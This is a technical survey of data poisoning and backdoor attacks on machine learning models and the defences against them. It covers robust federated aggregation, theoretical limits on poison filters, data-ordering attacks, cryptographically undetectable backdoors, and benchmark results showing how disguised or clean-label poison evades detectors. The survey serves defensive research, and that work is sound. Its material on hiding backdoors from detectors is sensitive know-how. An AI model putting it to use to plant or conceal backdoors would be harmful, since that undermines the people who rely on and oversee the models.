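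Robust averaging can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 contributors whose data differed. The plain average, trimmed mean and norm clipping each gave 86.6% accuracy, the geometric median 84.6% and Bulyan 81.1%. Krum gave 46.9%, so adopting it as a precaution would have lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

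### Using past rounds and mixing updates

The rules above treat every round separately, which lets a small bias hide in the noise each time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed using past rounds too. Each contributor sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) g_t

Here g_t is the gradient in round t, and β (unrelated to the trimmed mean's β) sets how much weight past gradients get. If the noise in each round is independent and the model changes slowly, averaging multiplies the noise's variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value. In the ten-contributor example, the honest standard deviation would fall from 0.19 to 0.04. A contributor who kept sending 0.7 would then be 7 standard deviations below the average instead of 1.6.

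This calculation assumes that honest contributors differ only by chance. No amount of averaging removes lasting differences between their data, and an attacker can hide among those differences. Momentum also requires contributors to take part often enough to build a history, which one phone among a billion will rarely do.

Allouah and colleagues added a step called nearest-neighbour mixing for contributors with different data. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. Honest updates then lie closer together, and each is more representative of the whole group. They proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

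8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

This is close to the best possible when f is small compared with n. But it is lower than κ only if fewer than a ninth of the contributors are malicious, so above that fraction the theorem guarantees no improvement.

Their experiments used a much larger share than that, with 4 malicious contributors out of 17. They trained with momentum on MNIST, divided the digits very unevenly among contributors and ran five attacks, including an optimised version of Baruch and colleagues' attack. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Bucketing is an earlier method that averages updates in random groups before applying the rule.

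| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing made every rule much better in its worst case, but it didn't help in every test. Under the attack from Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect should still prefer mixing.

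Without malicious contributors, the accuracy was 98.0%, which is 19 percentage points above the highest worst-case accuracy among the defences. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because each is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, and a server would need trusted test data to know when to stop. Momentum alone did not solve the problem here, since Krum with momentum did no better than guessing.

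### How many contributors an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that these experiments let the attacker control far too many contributors. Attack papers commonly assume that up to 25% of contributors are malicious, and defence papers assume up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean about 250 million phones. Their own experiments tested much smaller shares, using existing attacks and stronger ones they developed.

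They found that when updates were combined with a plain average, poisoned data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points on three data sets. When robust rules were used and 1% of devices were malicious, data poisoning and model poisoning each lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

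One reason is probably that the server invites only a few devices to each round. If it chooses 50 at random and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200, and honest updates can repair the damage in between. By contrast, Blanchard and colleagues' attacker takes part in every round and can set the average to anything.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' own figures for model poisoning make it hard to accept their conclusion that even the plain average is highly robust in practice. When just 0.01% of devices sent malicious updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters, from 85.4% to 76.4% on the Purchase data and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. An attacker would need 100,000 phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's devices, but a fall of ten percentage points would be a serious failure. The case for a rule that needs little computation,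 such as norm clipping, is much stronger than the case for no defence.

The objection is also weaker for small groups. In a federation of 20 hospitals, one compromised hospital is 5% of the contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in such groups, even against the plain average. They argue that model poisoning is unlikely there because of contracts and professionally maintained software, but this is a judgement about institutions rather than an experimental result. For phones, the objection depends on how much it costs to control a device. If an attacker can cheaply register fake ones, a share of several per cent is no longer unrealistic.

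Their study covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so it does not address the backdoors in *Attack of the Tails*. Those backdoors do not affect the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, and updates from honest contributors do little to correct them.

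## What it means for poison to preserve the data distribution

In the ten-contributor example, the two malicious contributors who sent 0.7 went unnoticed because an honest contributor had also sent 0.7. Poisoned training examples can go unnoticed in the same way, and the more closely they match clean ones, the fewer of them a filter can remove.

Let m be the quantity that the defender measures, such as a photograph's pixels, its representation or the gradient it produces. Among clean examples m has some distribution P, and among poisoned examples it has a distribution Q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event A:

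TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the defender records only whether a photograph was taken at night, and this is true of 10% of the clean photographs and 15% of the poisoned ones, the distance is 0.05. Poison is distribution-preserving in m if this distance is close to zero.

The definition always needs a named quantity, because poison can match clean data in one quantity and differ sharply in another.

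| Quantity | Poison that matches clean data in it | Where the same poison differs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Photographs picked at random from the clean data and relabelled "speed limit" | Labels given inputs |
| Labels given inputs | Speed-limit signs with a sticker, correctly labelled | Raw inputs |
| Representations | Stickered stop signs that the network places among real speed-limit signs | Raw inputs and labels |
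| Gradients | Emails with a nonsense word that the spam filter already gets right by a wide margin | Raw inputs |
| Whole-dataset statistics, such as class sizes | Equal numbers of stop signs and speed-limit signs with their labels exchanged | Labels given inputs |

In the last row, the images and labels look normal separately, but the pairs look unusual. A defender who combines measurements can therefore catch poison that passes each one separately.

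*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of poison that matches the clean data in only one quantity. The data are points in a plane with two possible labels, and the detector reduces each labelled point to its position along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows that direction poisons about half of 150 points, giving them wrong labels but leaving the distribution of this position unchanged. A standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise suspicion, yet the poison changed the classifier's decisions. The detector ignores the perpendicular direction, where the poisoned points are about seven standard deviations from the clean ones by the paper's formula.

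### The limit on filters

A filter that measures m removes an example whenever m falls in some region A. Its true positive rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). By the definition of total variation distance, these can't differ by more than TV(P, Q), so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(P, Q)

This is true of every region, so a better algorithm or threshold cannot overcome the limit, and the defender has to measure something else.

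Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 photographs (1%) are poisoned, the distance is 0.05, and the company accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The true positive rate is then at most 10%, so the filter removes at most 100 poisoned photographs along with 4,950 clean ones. At best, about 2% of what it removes is poison, and the poison rate in the remaining data falls from 1% to 0.95%. Discarding photographs at random would have left it at 1%. To catch 90% of the poison, the company would have to accept a false positive rate of at least 85% and lose more than 84,000 clean photographs.

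A distance of 0.05 is very small. For two bell curves of equal width, it means the averages are about an eighth of a standard deviation apart. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, as in one of Tran and colleagues' attacks, the distance is about 0.95 and a good filter can remove nearly all the poison.

But a large distance doesn't guarantee that a defender will find the poison, because they still have to know which region to remove. Pichler and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for detectors that know the clean distribution exactly but not the attack, and only have to decide whether a dataset contains poison. If the number of possible examples is infinite, for any such detector there is some clean distribution and some poison for which it does no better than guessing, even though the two distributions barely overlap. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a detector would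 need at least 10^3697 training examples to achieve a 10% error rate against every attack.

For example, suppose every possible image is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker picks poison from a secret list of one in every thousand possible images. Anyone with the list could remove all the poison and lose only 0.1% of the clean data. Without the list, the poisoned images look like any others until the attacker happens to pick the same one twice. Real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible images in this way. Pichler and colleagues' theorem rules out a detector that works against every attack, but they stress that detection can work in specific settings.

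### Why some difference must remain

Distribution-preserving poison can create a backdoor because it never matches clean data in every respect. If it did, an ordinary training algorithm would learn nothing unusual from it.

Training turns a dataset into a model, so the distributions of poisoned and clean datasets must differ at least as much as the distributions of models they produce. Suppose the backdoor appears in 90% of training runs on poisoned datasets and in none on clean ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions of complete datasets, including the order of their examples, must then be at least 0.9. If half of all datasets were poisoned, some test could tell them from clean ones with an error rate of at most 5%. One such test is to train a model on the dataset and show it the trigger, which the attacker can do but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't.

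The difference can be spread thinly, however. When examples are drawn independently, Pichler and colleagues' analysis gives

TV(datasets) ≤ εN · TV(P, Q)

where N is the number of examples, εN is the expected number of poisoned ones, and P and Q now describe complete examples, labels included. With 250 poisoned examples, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a distance of 0.9 between datasets requires a distance of only 0.0036 between individual examples. That does not prove that anyone could build a working backdoor from such faint poison, but this inequality does not rule it out.

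The remaining difference may be in a quantity that nobody measures, like the perpendicular direction in Pichler and colleagues' example. It may affect only rare inputs, such as emails with a nonsense word, which Sever's guarantee doesn't rule out because it covers only average loss. It may also be in the correlations between examples or in their order.

### What a whole dataset can reveal

In the example of night photographs, with a poison rate of 1%, a photograph taken at night has a 1.5% chance of being poisoned, which is little reason to remove it. The poison raises the share of night photographs in the dataset from 10% to 10.05%. In a dataset of N photographs, that adds 0.0005N night photographs, while their number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.3√N.

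With 100,000 photographs, the poison raises the number of night photographs by 50. The standard deviation of that number is 95, so the defender wouldn't notice. With 10 million, the increase is 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 950. The increase is then more than five standard deviations, so the defender can be nearly sure that something has changed, but they still can't tell which photographs are responsible. Removing every night photograph would catch 15% of the poison and lose 10% of the clean data, however large the dataset is.

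This test also requires the defender to know that the clean share is 10% and not 10.05%. One winter with more photographs than usual could change the share by more than the poison does. For text collected from the web, nobody has a clean baseline that precise.

Whole-dataset tests work much better when the difference is concentrated in a few examples. Suppose 5% of the poisoned photographs contain a mark that never appears in clean ones. The distance is again 0.05, but 100,000 photographs would include about 50 with the mark. A defender who recognised the mark would need to see only one of them to detect the poisoning. They could remove all 50 without losing clean data, but 950 poisoned photographs would remain.

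Correlations between examples can reveal poison even when the distance for single examples is zero. Suppose an attacker picks one clean photograph at random and adds 1,000 copies of it. Each copy, on its own, has the same distribution as a clean photograph, so a filter that examines one photograph at a time can do no better than chance. But a search for duplicates finds the copies. The limits above assume independent examples, so they do not apply to this search.

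Activation clustering and spectral signatures also depend on comparing many examples at once, because a single representation gives no hint of which direction matters.

### When only the order changes

An attack most clearly preserves the distribution of examples when it leaves every example and label unchanged. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a network received its training data.

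Order matters because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. After a series of small steps of size η, the parameters are approximately

θ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k

where θ is the starting point, g_j is the gradient of batch j at θ, and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second includes only pairs in which batch k came before batch j, so it depends on the order. Training normally shuffles the data at random, which stops this term from consistently favouring any particular outcome.

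Reordering the batches without changing their contents cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. It barely affected a model that classified news articles. When Shumailov and colleagues also moved individual examples between batches, the attack used the first pass through the data to collect examples. For almost all of the training after that, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

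An attacker can also plant a backdoor with unaltered images. Because training combines the gradients in a batch, a batch of ordinary images can change the parameters in nearly the same way as a batch of images containing the trigger. With a trigger that covered the whole image, the attack success rate was 91% when the attacker could see the model and 56% when they could not, compared with 99.7% for ordinary poisoning. These rates varied widely between target classes. With a trigger that covered less of the image, the rates were 34% and 18%, where chance was about 11%.

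The backdoor attack changed the order of the images, but it also repeated some and left out others, so a defender who counted how often each image appeared might notice it. Both attacks require control of the software that feeds data to the network, which a dishonest crowd worker does not have. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from.

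Recent work suggests that the effect depends on how much of the order the attacker controls. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an attack that rearranged only a short section at the start of the data. Accuracy fell modestly, and the models kept learning. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that an ordering signal left the overall data distribution unchanged, and that the gradients within each batch looked normal. The signal did appear in correlations between successive batches, so a defender who recorded gradients over time could look for it there.

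Order affects ordinary poison too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, poison at the beginning of training was mostly ineffective, because later training on clean data removed its effect. Poison worked best when spread evenly through the data. Random shuffling is a good defence against ordering attacks, but it also spreads ordinary poison evenly, which helps the attacker. A defender who trusts some sources more than others might do better to train on the less trusted data first, although Souly and colleagues did not test this defence.

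### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

If a tennis ball is added to a picture of something else, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, can label the picture "tennis ball". The classifier learned this behaviour from unaltered data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call such features natural backdoors, and cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They also planted a backdoor by adding hats to ImageNet photographs of cats, whose labels remained correct. The resulting classifiers tended to label other pictures "cat" when a hat appeared in them.

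Suppose two companies have identical sets of cat photographs, many with hats. In one set an attacker added the hats, and in the other the cats' owners had dressed them up. Any method that examines only the data must give the same answer for both sets, so it will be wrong about one. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about natural data or about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature.

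Existing defences make assumptions about the poison. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's latent space. Other methods assume that the trigger is small or has a simple shape, which isn't true of a trigger such as a hat. Some assume that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but clean-label poison can break this assumption because its labels are correct.

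The argument applies only to the contents of a dataset. Records of who supplied each photograph, and when, could distinguish the two companies' hats. A defender may not need to distinguish them, though. If the model should never use a hat to decide whether the answer is "cat", then doing so is a fault regardless of who caused it.

Khaddaj and colleagues adopt a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a given feature, let g(k) be how strongly models favour the given label on examples with that feature, on average, after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

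s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that, with p poisoned examples, the trigger's strength at a chosen fraction of p exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by some margin. They justify this by arguing that a successful backdoor must raise g from a low value with no poison to a high value with p poisoned examples, so g must rise steeply somewhere. They add that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to look for the weaker one.

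That last step is doubtful, because an attacker may prefer a weaker but more convenient trigger, such as the ordinary file path in Hu and colleagues' study, which users supply themselves. A defence that removed only the strongest feature could then discard harmless examples and leave the backdoor in place.

Khaddaj and colleagues turned the assumption into a filter. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used them to estimate how much each training example affected the predictions on every other example. Poisoned examples should reinforce one another, so the filter searches for the group with the strongest mutual effect. Finding that group exactly would take too long, so the filter runs many approximate searches and removes the examples that appear most often in the results, usually 10% of the data.

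The tests covered eight attacks, which poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the whole training set. Without a defence, the networks classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger correctly. After filtering with the strongest-feature filter and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A competing filter, which assumes that poison doesn't help accuracy on clean examples, did slightly better in six of the eight tests and reduced clean accuracy less. But it reached only 71% on one of the clean-label attacks, where the strongest-feature filter reached 85%.

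The assumption initially failed for one attack with a poison rate of 5%. Half of the training set contained enough poison for the networks to learn the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Even with the true poisoned group supplied, strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a real defender would have to guess the subset size.

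### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application once a tiny change is made to it, and sell that change to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the bank may have no practical way of detecting the backdoor.

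The first result applies to any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The bank can test the classifier on as many applications as it likes, but no efficient algorithm will find one on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as does much of modern cryptography. However, the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network's parameters.

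The second result covers that kind of inspection, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer parameters come from random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even when given every parameter and all the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The company uses the bank's own data and the agreed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers, so filtering the data doesn't help because it contains no poison.

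This kind of concealment can work even when the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean distributions is large. The theorem rules out only efficient tests for distinguishing the tampered random numbers from genuine ones. A defender with unlimited computing time could in principle tell them apart.

In both results the attacker controls training, so neither shows that someone who only contributes data could hide a backdoor equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would not hide one as well, and they cite the success of spectral signatures. This is weak support, because the method often failed in later tests by Hayase and colleagues.

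*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a stronger reason, which applies to attacks in which only the labels of the poison depend on the secret rule that defines a trigger. If training on those labels produces a model that recognises new triggers, then the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. In the secret-list example, a model could memorise the listed images it was trained on, but the backdoor would not work on other images from the list.

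Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules that sorted sequences of 16 numbers into triggers and non-triggers. One rule depended on a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models classified new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 positions using a secret key. Both sides' models classified new sequences at chance level, although the attacker's had memorised enough to get 82% to 87% of their training examples right.

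The theorem does not cover clean-label poison, where the information is in the inputs instead of the labels. It also assumes the defender has representative examples of the trigger, labelled as such. Kaneko suggests these could come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an attack. A defender filtering data before the first training run usually has neither source.

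## Tests on image and tabular classifiers

An attacker who trains the network, like the outside company in Goldwasser and colleagues' scenario, can shape its representations directly. Tan and Shokri (2019) tested filters against such an attacker in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. This attacker is stronger than the one Chen and colleagues assumed for activation clustering, who controls only the data.

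### An attacker who trains the network

Tan and Shokri used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put a white square on 5% of the training images and labelled them as one target class. Poison made up 31% of that class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on GTSRB. They trained one network normally and another so that its representations of clean and poisoned images were nearly alike. They then filtered the data with each network, retrained on what was left and measured the attack success rate. For activation clustering, they assumed that the defender always removes the cluster with the higher share of poison.

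| Network and data | Spectral signatures, ordinary backdoor | Spectral signatures, hidden backdoor | Activation clustering, ordinary backdoor | Activation clustering, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

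With the hidden backdoor in the VGG network on CIFAR-10, k-means separated poisoned from clean images no better than a random split. On the traffic signs, spectral signatures did worse than chance. The filter removed 69% of the target class. Removing that many images at random would have left about 31% of the poison, but the filter left 54% with VGG and 69% with DenseNet. The DenseNet figures imply that almost every image still in the class was poisoned. Tan and Shokri don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on clean images, but a defender would probably notice if a network had been retrained with almost no genuine examples of one sign.

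This attack hides the poison in the attacker's network and leaves the training images unchanged. Both filters require the defender to have those images, so the defender could ignore the supplied network, train a new one in the ordinary way and filter with that. The results should then resemble those for the ordinary backdoor. The attack is most dangerous to a defender who relies on representations from a network that somebody else trained.

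Tan and Shokri also tested pruning, which removes the neurons that respond most differently to clean and triggered inputs. Pruning needs no training data, but they assumed that the defender had reconstructed the trigger perfectly. In the VGG network on CIFAR-10, pruning eliminated the hidden backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Pruning was unreliable even against the ordinary backdoor, failing in two of the four combinations of network and data.

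### Hiding poison with data alone

Chen and colleagues had expected that an attacker who controls only the data would find it hard to make poisoned examples activate the network as clean ones do. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, using poison designed to make the network combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image. A network that learns the trigger as a separate rule tends to represent it very strongly, which separates ordinary poison from clean images. An earlier version of the study, *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, is the source of the 35% size limit for activation clustering.

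Their main tests used CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, about 0.3% of the training set. The disguised attacks also included 150 or 300 correctly labelled images with a trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining and, in brackets, the share of the mislabelled images that each filter found.

| Poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
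|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 99.9% | 1.1% (100%) | 1.3% (98%) | 0.8% (100%) |
| Blended image, ordinary | 89.0% | 87.8% (0%) | 58.6% (54%) | 5.7% (96%) |
| Blended image, disguised | 76.5% | 76.0% (0%) | 62.0% (13%) | 69.0% (7%) |
| Patches, disguised | 97.5% | 97.5% (0%) | 93.1% (10%) | 94.8% (0%) |

Clean accuracy was between 91.4% and 91.7% throughout, compared with 92.0% for an unpoisoned network, so it gave the defender no warning.

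The SPECTRE results for the blended image are the best evidence here, because SPECTRE found nearly all the ordinary poison and hardly any of the disguised poison with the same trigger image. The zeros for activation clustering are much weaker evidence, because that method also found none of the ordinary blended poison. The 150 poisoned images were probably too few to form a cluster. When Qi and colleagues doubled the ordinary poison to 300 images, activation clustering found 85% of it.

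When an attack used only 50 ordinary blended images, SPECTRE still found 84% of them, and the attack success rate fell from 70% to 9%.

The disguise also made the attack less effective. As Qi and colleagues strengthened the disguise, the share of poison that SPECTRE found fell from 67% to zero, while the attack success rate without any defence fell from 89% to 74%. Strengthening it further reduced the success rate to 57%. With as many as 1,000 mislabelled images, the filters began to find the poison, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger despite the disguise.

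Chen and colleagues were therefore too optimistic, but the disguised poison did not match the clean data completely. Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary between the poisoned and clean images and could still see a difference in the representations, though they knew which images were poisoned and a defender would not. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only data can remove the remaining difference.

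Results on other data and networks were less clear. On GTSRB, SPECTRE found none of the disguised poison, but it also found none in three ordinary attacks. It probably filtered the wrong class. Spectral signatures, which filters every class, found 43% of the disguised blended poison and 74% of the disguised patches, but discarded 18% and 25% of the clean data respectively. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, spectral signatures found more than half the poison in both disguised attacks, while SPECTRE again found none. A defender could not have predicted from the first table that spectral signatures, the older filter, would do better.

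Qi and colleagues also tried defences that do not rely on separate representations. Neural Cleanse searches the trained network for a small change that moves inputs into one class, then trains the network to ignore it. This reduced the success rate of the disguised patches from 97.5% to 2.2%, with 89.2% clean accuracy. The disguised blended image, which covers the whole picture, still succeeded 72.4% of the time after this defence.

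Another defence, STRIP, can screen inputs to a deployed model by mixing each one with clean images and checking whether the prediction stays unusually stable. It caught 99% of inputs with the disguised patches, at a false positive rate of 10%. The attacker could choose less conspicuous triggers after deployment, but the attack then worked less often. When STRIP caught only 35% of the triggered inputs, the attack success rate was 60%.

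### Correct labels and hidden triggers

A person who checked the labels in Qi and colleagues' data could still find the mislabelled images. The poisoned images in *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) have correct labels and changes too small to notice easily. They contain no visible trigger, which appears only after deployment. They differ from clean ones in their gradients, because they have to change the network's parameters much as images with the trigger would.

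With 500 poisoned images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack worked 85% of the time. The attack works if the network puts images from one chosen class into another when they contain the trigger.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Training that limits each example's influence and adds noise | 13.1% | 70.0% |
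| Training on mixtures of images | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| STRIP | 62.7% | 92.2% |

Activation clustering stopped most of the attack but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Few companies would accept that loss on the chance that their data contain poison. Spectral signatures was a better compromise, cutting the attack success rate by more than half, to 37%, while lowering accuracy by about two points. Its results varied a lot, with an error margin of ten points on the success rate. Souri and colleagues also used Neural Cleanse as a detector, and it flagged none of the poisoned classes. None of the six defences removed examples for having unusual gradients, although gradients are where this poison should be easiest to find.

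The attacker in these tests knew the type of network that the defender would train. Chen and colleagues had predicted that small, calculated changes might fail without this knowledge, and they were partly right. When Souri and colleagues designed the poison on a single network of a different type, the attack success rate without any defence was between 29% and 57%. Designing it on several other types raised the rate to between 42% and 70%. The success rate also fell with less poison, to 25% with 50 images.

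A trigger can also be hard to see because it is spread over the whole image. A faint wave pattern, for example, barely changes any single pixel but is concentrated in a few spatial frequencies. Qi and colleagues examined SIG, a clean-label attack of this kind. It had to poison about 2% of the training set to work reasonably well, and a plot of the network's representations showed the poisoned images clearly separated from the clean ones. A plot is weaker evidence than a filtering test, but it suggests that a filter that uses representations can detect a trigger that a human viewer would miss.

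### Poison against one group of ordinary inputs

The attacks described so far rely on a trigger. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied poison that makes a model less accurate on one group of ordinary inputs, such as people of a certain age and education, with little effect on everyone else. In its basic form, the poison consists of natural examples from the group with the wrong label, so the inputs follow the clean distribution and only their labels differ.

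The researchers measured the amount of poison relative to the number of clean training examples in the target group. On UCI Adult, a table of census records, a small neural network was 83.7% accurate without poison. Adding as many poisoned records as the group contained, about 48 in the worst case, lowered accuracy on that group by 37.5 percentage points. Twice as much poison lowered it by 67 points. In another test with twice as much poison, accuracy on Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 150 poisoned images lowered accuracy on one group by 74 points.

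These are the worst-affected groups, and many others suffered less. The CIFAR-10 attacker also knew the defender's network. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the groups using a different network, the damage was only about 16 points.

They tested Sever and TRIM on photographs of faces. TRIM repeatedly removes the examples the model fits worst. They gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across four of the worst-affected groups at each poison level.

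| Poison relative to the size of the group | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| Equal | 19 points | 14 points | 9 points |
| Double | 33 points | 12 points | 18 points |

Sever reduced the damage in 11 of the 12 tests and TRIM in nine, so both defences were useful on average. This fits Sever's theory, because damage to a group of ordinary inputs slightly raises the average clean loss, which a backdoor need not do. Jagielski and colleagues describe both defences as inconsistent, which is true of individual groups. In one case, TRIM increased the damage from 24 to 26 points.

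TRIM can make a poisoning attack more damaging when the poisoned points outnumber the real points in the group they target. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with three artificial groups of 20 points each, adding 30 poisoned points to one of them. The model learned the attacker's label for that group and fitted its real points badly, so TRIM removed real points and kept the poisoned ones.

The backdoor filters did less well. Activation clustering removed 26% of the face training set, including all the poison, but the damage to the worst group fell only from 22 to 19 points. On film reviews, it removed 31% of the data, including 45% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the reviews but only 13% of the poison, which is slightly worse than removing reviews at random. The damage on reviews stayed at about 50 points with either filter.

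Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot resist these attacks. The proof covers learners that choose a label for each of k separate groups in the data using only that group's examples. If 40 examples in a group have one label and 40 have the other, such a learner cannot tell which label is correct. For any dataset of n examples, an attacker who adds at most n/k poisoned examples can ensure that, more than half the time, every such learner returns a different model from the one it would have learned from clean data. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). If that group makes up 1% of 10,000 records, fewer than 200 poisoned records are enough, with near certainty.

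The theorem applies to methods such as nearest neighbours, but real networks don't always decide group by group. Even with twice as much poison as clean data in a group, accuracy never fell to zero. The theorem also assumes that the defender uses only an algorithm and the training data. A person could discover which label was right by checking the labels of a varied set of validation examples, if the set included the affected group.

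### Searching outside a class's ordinary features

Some defenders receive only the trained network. Several detectors for this case take each class in turn and search for the input that the network assigns to it most strongly. A backdoored class tends to allow an unusually strong response, because the trigger adds to the effect of the class's ordinary features. But some classes without a backdoor are easy to recognise, and their ordinary features can produce a response just as strong.

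Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, therefore exclude the ordinary features from the search. In one version of their method, the detector looks for an input z that minimises

−[g_t(z) − max_(k≠t) g_k(z)] + λC_t(z)

where g_k(z) is the network's score for class k. The bracket is the margin by which class t beats the next-best class. C_t(z) measures how closely the representation of z resembles the ordinary features of class t, which the defender estimates from ten trusted clean images, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

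A linear classifier shows why this should help. Suppose its parameters for the speed-limit class are a weighted sum of the clean speed-limit signs and one stickered stop sign. If the search may use only directions perpendicular to all the clean speed-limit signs, the clean part of the sum adds nothing to the score. The stickered stop sign's contribution can still add to it, and the largest possible score is the length of the part of that contribution that no combination of clean speed-limit signs can reproduce. For a class without poison, the largest score is zero. The test would miss a backdoor only if some combination of clean speed-limit signs could reproduce the poison exactly, and this is the sense of "preserving the distribution" that matters for this detector.

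The table compares an existing detector, MMBD, on CIFAR-10 with and without the change. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the target class. All the attacks except the clean-label one affect images from a single class.

| Attack, with poison as a share of the training set | MMBD | MMBD with the change |
|---|---|---|
| None (share of clean networks correctly passed) | 86% | 96% |
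| Patch, 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Patch, 0.1%, plus 0.1% correctly labelled poison | 40% | 70% |
| Clean-label attack, 5% | 30% | 76% |
| Slight warping of the image, 5% | 0% | 20% |

Yang and colleagues improved the detector in most tests, but it still missed the warping attack four times out of five. Correctly labelled poison made the backdoor harder to detect, as in Qi and colleagues' attacks. Each percentage comes from ten networks, with five runs of the detector on each, so the differences are less certain than they would be with 50 separate networks.

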